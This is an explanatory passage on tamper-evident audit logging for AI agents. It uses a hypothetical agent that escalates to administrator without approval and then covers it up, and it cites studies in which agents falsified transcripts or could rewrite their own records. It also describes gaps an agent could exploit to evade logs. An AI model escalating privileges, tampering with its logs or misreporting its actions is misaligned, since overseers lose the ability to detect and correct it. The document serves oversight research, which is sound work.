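An *audit log* is a record of events in the order they happened. Each entry usually shows which account acted, what it did, which file or setting it affected, and when. A monitor can catch the escalation in Episode A as it happens only if it is running at step 11. A log lets a later check find the escalation, because the system writes an entry at step 11 and that entry is still there after step 40.

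### Making the past part of the final state

An end-state check can't distinguish Episode A from an honest repair because both end in the same state. They leave different logs, so the check can distinguish them if it reads the pair (s_t, L_t) instead of s_t alone, where L_t is the list of log entries after step t. If the log is *append-only*, programs can add entries but can't change or delete them, so L_(t+1) always begins with L_t. The agent can still return s_t to an earlier value, but it can't remove the entries its actions added to the log. When it removes its account from the list of administrators, the log gains a removal entry and keeps the grant entry.

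The check can still use only the first and last states, and it can even compute a trajectory-integrated measure. From a logged grant at step 11 and removal at step 14, it can calculate that the agent spent three steps at level 4, for a summed excess of 12.

Checking the audit log fails if the agent can edit the log, because the agent can then restore it too. The check also needs a rule for interpreting the entries. Legitimate repairs add entries too, so a check that failed an episode for any unexpected difference in the log would fail every episode unless someone listed the entries each task should produce.

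### The entries that reveal Episode A

| Record | Content in Episode A | What would be unclear without it |
|---|---|---|
| Grant | At step 11, the agent's account joins the list of administrators | Whether the agent ever had the rights |
| Authorisation | No approval for this account | Whether the operators had agreed |
| Actions | At steps 12 and 13, commands run as administrator and the files they opened | What the agent did with the rights |
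| Removal | At step 14, the account leaves the list | How long the agent kept the rights |

The missing approval distinguishes Episode A from an ordinary approved elevation, but a missing entry is evidence only if the log that should contain it is complete. Zhao (2026), in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, illustrates this with a hypothetical firm that requires a person to approve every external email with an attachment before an agent sends it. For one email, the agent's own log contains a confirmation from its chat window, but the log of the separate server that issues permissions has no matching grant. If the server's log is complete for that period, the agent broke the policy. For another email, the firm lost the server's log for that hour while moving its storage. The verdict is "undecidable", because an approval may have existed.

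An approval also has to specify what it covers. In Zhao's example, it must name the recipient and contain a fingerprint of the attachment. If an approval reads only "administrator access", an auditor can't tell which uses of those rights the operators approved.

### A small hash chain

If an agent can alter the log, the next best thing is to make alterations detectable. A *hash function* turns any piece of data into a short, fixed-length value. With a secure hash function, changing the data almost certainly changes the value, and nobody can feasibly find different data with the same value. In a *hash chain*, the value for each entry depends on the entry and on the value before it:

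h_i = H(h_(i−1), entry_i)

Suppose each log entry has a numerical code. A toy hash function multiplies the previous hash value by 31, adds the entry's code and keeps the last three digits. The chain starts from 0.

| Entry | Code | Previous value | New value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Agent edits the report script | 320 | 0 | 320 |
| 2. Agent's account becomes an administrator | 215 | 320 | 135 |
| 3. Agent runs a command as administrator | 407 | 135 | 592 |
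| 4. Account stops being an administrator | 138 | 592 | 490 |
| 5. Agent restarts the job | 560 | 490 | 750 |

If someone deletes entries 2 to 4, entry 5 follows entry 1. An auditor who recalculates the chain gets 31 × 320 + 560 = 10,480, so the last value should be 480, but the log still has 750. The deletion is obvious. (With this toy function, someone could easily choose a false entry that also produced 750. A real one, such as SHA-256, makes that infeasible.)

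However, someone who can rewrite the whole log can also replace 750 with 480, which makes the shorter chain consistent. To detect this, the auditor needs a copy of the 750 that the agent can't reach. *aiAuthZ* (2026), a system that authorises agents' actions from a separate machine, gives every log entry a sequence number, its own hash and the previous entry's hash. Operators can copy the latest hash to outside storage, and they need that copy to detect a rewrite of the entire log.

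A long interval between saved copies of the log chain's latest hash creates the same kind of gap as infrequent polling. If one copy is saved after entry 1 and the next after entry 5, an agent that removes entries 2 to 4 before the second save leaves a chain that matches both copies.

### Protecting entries written before a compromise

Schneier and Kelsey (1998), in *Cryptographic Support for Secure Logs on Untrusted Machines*, found a way to protect entries between contacts with the outside. The machine that keeps the log first shares a secret key, A_0, with a trusted machine. It then adds each entry as follows:

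1. It extends the hash chain.
2. It uses the current key, A_j, to compute an authentication code for the new hash. Nobody can compute this code without the key.
3. It hashes A_j to get the next key, A_(j+1).
4. It permanently deletes A_j.

An intruder who takes over after entry k finds only A_(k+1). Hashes can't be run backwards, so the intruder can't recover A_k or forge the code on any earlier entry. The trusted machine still has A_0, from which it can calculate every key and check the whole log. An entry isn't protected if the intruder takes over before the logging machine has replaced that entry's key.

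The method detects deletion only when the two machines next communicate, and it doesn't prevent it. Schneier and Kelsey point out that prevention requires hardware that can't erase, such as a write-once disk or a paper printout. They add that if a fast, reliable connection is always available, the logging machine can send each entry to the trusted machine as it writes it. The trusted machine should accept entries from the agent's machine but no commands to edit or delete them, so that an agent with administrator rights on its own machine has no authority over the copy.

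Neither approach protects what the machine writes after the intruder takes control, because the intruder can then leave out log entries or invent them. Crosby and Wallach (2009), in *Efficient Data Structures for Tamper-Evident Logging*, aim for the same guarantee, which they call forward integrity. They arrange the hashes in a tree, so an auditor can check one entry without recalculating the entire chain. According to *Right to History* (2026), which applies such trees to agents' actions, Crosby and Wallach's method needs only 3 kilobytes of proof for a log of 80 million events.

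In Episode A, the most important log entry is the record of the grant. It is also the most exposed, because the machine writes it at about the moment the agent gains the power to alter the log. In *Rethinking Tamper-Evident Logging*, Zhao, Shoaib and colleagues (2025) describe Nitro, a logger they designed for this situation. They assume that an attacker gains full control so soon after the escalation appears in the log that there is no time to pass the entry to an ordinary program for protection. Nitro therefore authenticates the entry immediately, inside the core of the operating system.

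If this works, the auditor may find a valid entry for the grant but no reliable entries after it. The auditor can then establish that the agent became an administrator, but not what it did next. A log on a separate account server or network gateway could show some of the missing actions, since administrator rights on the agent's machine don't give the agent control of those systems.

### Intact logs with missing entries

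A log can be incomplete or false even if nobody tampers with it afterwards. In *Hearsay*, Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested this with a coding agent called aider. They added a hash chain to the log written by its harness, the software that runs a model's tool calls and normally also records them. They then made the harness omit one of the model's replies in 14 runs and invent a sentence in another 14. The hash chain passed verification in all 28 runs because the log had not changed since the harness wrote it.

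They also examined 16 agent frameworks, and in every one, only the harness wrote the record. Omissions also occurred without sabotage. In 19 of 28 runs with one of the models they tested, unmodified SWE-agent rejected some of the model's replies and recorded neither the replies nor the rejections.

Zhao proves that stronger signatures can't solve the problem of omitted actions. If an agent's log might omit an unapproved action, the log could be the same whether or not the agent took that action. A check that uses only the log must give the same result in both cases, so it can't safely conclude that the agent complied. *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026), a tamper-evident logger for agents, accordingly lists completeness among the properties it does not try to guarantee.

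A second record from a different source can reveal omissions in a log. Dai and colleagues kept a separate ledger of the messages between the harness and the model, and compared it with the harness's own record. Items found only in the ledger had been omitted by the harness, and items found only in the harness's record had been invented. Using rules fixed in advance, they detected 64 of 66 alterations in one set of runs, with no false alarms on 84 unaltered records. For privilege escalation, auditors could compare the agent's log with the operating system's record of permission changes. It also matters who runs the second log, because an outside auditor still has to trust the operator if the operator runs an append-only log itself (*A Black Box for Agentic Processes*, 2026).

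### Agents that can edit their own records

*Ring-0 by Default* (Li, Huang et al., 2026) compares coding agents with operating systems, which have long kept audit records out of reach of the programs being audited. The paper looked for counterparts to 116 standard operating-system mechanisms and found 65 missing, most of them protections. An agent's transcript often serves as its audit log, but the agent's own software writes the transcript to files that the agent's tools can change.

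Li and colleagues tested Claude Code, Codex CLI and Gemini CLI. With permission checks switched off, Claude Code and Codex CLI could rewrite their own transcripts. Gemini CLI could not, but only because an unrelated filter blocked the command. When resuming a saved session, each tool accepted a forged record as a genuine user message in all eight runs. These experiments tested what the software allows, so they don't indicate how often models would tamper with their records unprompted. The researchers recommend keeping an append-only log of every tool call outside the agent, with each action linked to the input that caused it.

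METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), which examined the Hugging Face incident, found that agents had falsified parts of about 7% of the transcripts it evaluated. The agents did this because they wrongly believed that the scorer would read the transcripts. All the falsification METR saw was on a small scale.

An agent has a reason to falsify an audit log when the log affects its score, or when the agent believes it does. Falsification weakens any penalty that depends on the log, just as missed detections do. Raising the penalty to compensate also gives the agent more to gain from falsification, so it is safer to keep the log where the agent cannot alter it.

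### Requests, effects and missing evidence

A log entry may record what an agent tried to do but not whether it worked. "Agent requested administrator rights" could describe a successful escalation or a refused request. In *A Study of Kernel Telemetry Options for Security-Oriented Provenance*, Houssel, Levillain and colleagues (2026) explain that many loggers have to record an operation both when it starts and when it finishes to capture whether the system allowed it, which roughly doubles the work.

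*AgentEval* (Gao, 2026) separates requests from effects when grading agents. In one test, a user, Alice, asked an agent to close a support ticket. The agent first tried to close it under another name. The system refused, and snapshots taken before and after this attempt were identical. The agent then closed the ticket correctly under Alice's name. AgentEval passed the run because the forbidden request had changed nothing, but it kept a record of the attempt. A check of only the end state would have missed the attempt, and a check that counted every request as a completed action would have reported a change that never happened.

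AgentEval can also return "unknown". In 30 complete runs, it found that the agent had met its obligations in 23 and violated them in two. The other five were unknown because the agent had asked for clarification and received no trusted answer. A separately written checker gave the same results for all 30, after Gao corrected how it handled refused actions. A simpler check of whether the agent had reached its goal marked the two violations and the five unknowns as failures.

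Missing evidence can look like misconduct if a checker doesn't allow for it. In a test on 192 shopping-assistant runs, Gao removed the information needed to judge whether the agent had completed a return. A basic checker marked every run as failed, although the agent had completed the return in 187. A version that allowed for missing evidence marked every run "unknown".

An auditor could report escalations in the same way. If the logs of 1,000 episodes show 10 with an escalation, 960 without one and 30 unknowns, the true rate is between 1% and 4%, assuming that the definite verdicts are correct. Counting the unknowns as passes would hide the upper figure. But an episode with missing entries, such as the agent's later commands, should still count as an escalation if other reliable entries establish one, for example by showing that the agent became an administrator without approval.

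Intact evidence can also belong to the wrong test. Gao made 48 faulty copies of the evidence from finished runs by deleting or corrupting files, or linking the evidence to the wrong settings or instructions. A check that only compared hashes accepted 36 of them because the files were intact, while AgentEval's full check accepted none.

### Shared accounts and information the agent read

A log entry shows which account was used, but it may not show who used it. In another part of Zhao's example, the email gateway recorded four messages from the agent's account, but the agent's log contained only three. The agent might have sent the fourth outside its normal route, its log might have lost an entry, or a person might have used the same account. This ambiguity is common because, as Li and colleagues found, coding agents generally act with their user's full authority and have no identity of their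 own. Giving each agent its own account would help, and using a separate credential for each run would also let auditors tell which run an action came from.

Some actions produce no log entry. For example, Nitro monitors 68 types of request to the operating system, while Houssel and colleagues count 407 in a recent version of Linux. Monitoring all of them would add a lot of overhead, and many have little to do with security, but a selective log, like event-driven monitoring, misses any action it isn't set up to detect.

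An agent's reads are particularly hard to assess from a log. An entry might record that the agent opened a configuration file at step 12, but not whether the file contained a harmless setting, an administrator's password, or both, or whether the agent used what it read. In Anthropic's case of the leaked answer, the important fact was that a search had returned the figure the model was supposed to estimate. A log of commands alone would show an ordinary search without its result.

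Logging the results of commands as well as the commands themselves would show what the agent received. An auditor could then look for figures from those results in the agent's answer, although a match wouldn't prove that the agent had copied them. The agent's own summary is a poor substitute for such a log. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (2026) examined 5,115 agent sessions and found that the final report mentioned 9.4% of the agent's actions on average. Sessions had a median of 59 actions and reports a median of four claims, so most of the omissions were probably for brevity.

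### Overhead and lost events

Hashing an agent's tool calls adds very little delay. *AuditWeave* (2026), a logging library, took 93 times as long to add an entry to a hash chain as to a plain list, but it still recorded about 44,600 events per second on one processor core, or one every 22 microseconds. A step by an agent typically takes at least tens of milliseconds.

Operating-system logs are much larger than logs of commands because one command can open many files and start several programs. Under heavy load, the logger may discard entries. Zhao, Shoaib and colleagues ran four loggers through seven stress tests, including simulating a mail server and compiling the Linux kernel.

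| Logger | Authenticates entries | Log data lost |
|---|---|---|
| QuickLog2 | Yes | 31–98% |
| eAudit | No | 0–4.9% |
| eAudit with authentication added | Yes | 9.8–52% |
| Nitro | Yes | 0–2.2% |

QuickLog2 added between 15.9% and 895% to the processor time of the programs it monitored. Nitro reduced this overhead by a factor of 10 to 25 in the stress tests and 2 to 10 in more ordinary use. Adding authentication to a fast logger can make it lose far more data, as the results for eAudit show, so Nitro's designers built logging and authentication together.

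Houssel and colleagues found similar losses in tools that build a graph of how programs and files affect one another. Four such tools lost 90 to 100% of events in most tests. In the same tests, eAudit, which only records a stream of events, lost none. It added 5.9% to processor time for network activity and 12% for file activity.

Losses on this scale could easily hide Episode A. Suppose it produces four entries: the grant, two administrator commands and the removal. If the logger loses 95% of entries at random, the grant entry has a 5% chance of surviving, and the chance that at least one of the four survives is about 19%. At Nitro's highest loss rate of 2.2%, the grant entry survives about 98% of the time. In practice, an overloaded logger may drop neighbouring entries together. Numbering events before they can be lost at least lets an auditor see the gap and return "unknown".

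### Storage, privacy and retention

Complete logs take up a lot of space. When Houssel and colleagues ran one small program 50,000 times, eAudit produced about 4.1 million records, or 82 per run. Operators can save space by keeping all records of permission changes and approvals but only some records of routine file activity, but they then risk discarding the entries that show what an agent did with its access.

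A log of everything an agent reads also contains a copy of any salary records or customer messages the agent opened. Zhao recommends that the second record contain only the fields an auditor needs for the decision. For Episode A, these could be the account, the permission, the times and the approval. Schneier and Kelsey's design encrypts each entry separately, so the trusted machine can let a reviewer read some types of entry but not others.

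Operators may also have to delete personal data while keeping the log verifiable. The system in *aiAuthZ* does this by hashing a fingerprint of the content instead of the content, so it can erase the content after a set period without breaking the hash chain. If the content was easy to guess, such as a salary in round numbers, someone might still recover it by testing guesses against the fingerprint, unless the system mixed a secret value into the fingerprint.

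The EU's AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to be able to record events automatically, from December 2027 for some uses and from August 2028 for AI in certain regulated products. Zhao points out that the Act doesn't specify which records would settle a particular claim about an agent, so a company could comply and still be unable to tell whether anyone had approved an escalation.

### Finding the escalation in time

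A log is useful only if someone or something examines it. METR's investigators had about 1,300 extremely long transcripts and relied heavily on AI agents that were often unreliable. Reviewers also miss alterations. In the study by Dai and colleagues, groups of three people judged whether records had been altered and, by majority vote, flagged 37% of altered records and 10% of unaltered ones. The AI model that best distinguished altered from unaltered records flagged 49% and 5%, respectively.

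Software can do much better on narrow questions. To find Episode A, it only has to match each grant of administrator rights with an approval and list those without one. Reviewers can then focus on those cases, although false alarms still take up their time, as they do with live monitoring.

In training, it hardly matters that the check happens after the episode, because the penalty only has to arrive before the model's next update. In ordinary use, however, the agent may have sent a secret file elsewhere long before anyone reads the log. The log can still help responders decide which passwords to change and which people to warn, if they have kept it. If a company deletes its logs after 90 days and someone uses a stolen password on day 120, investigators may see the new login but be unable to find out how the agent obtained the password.
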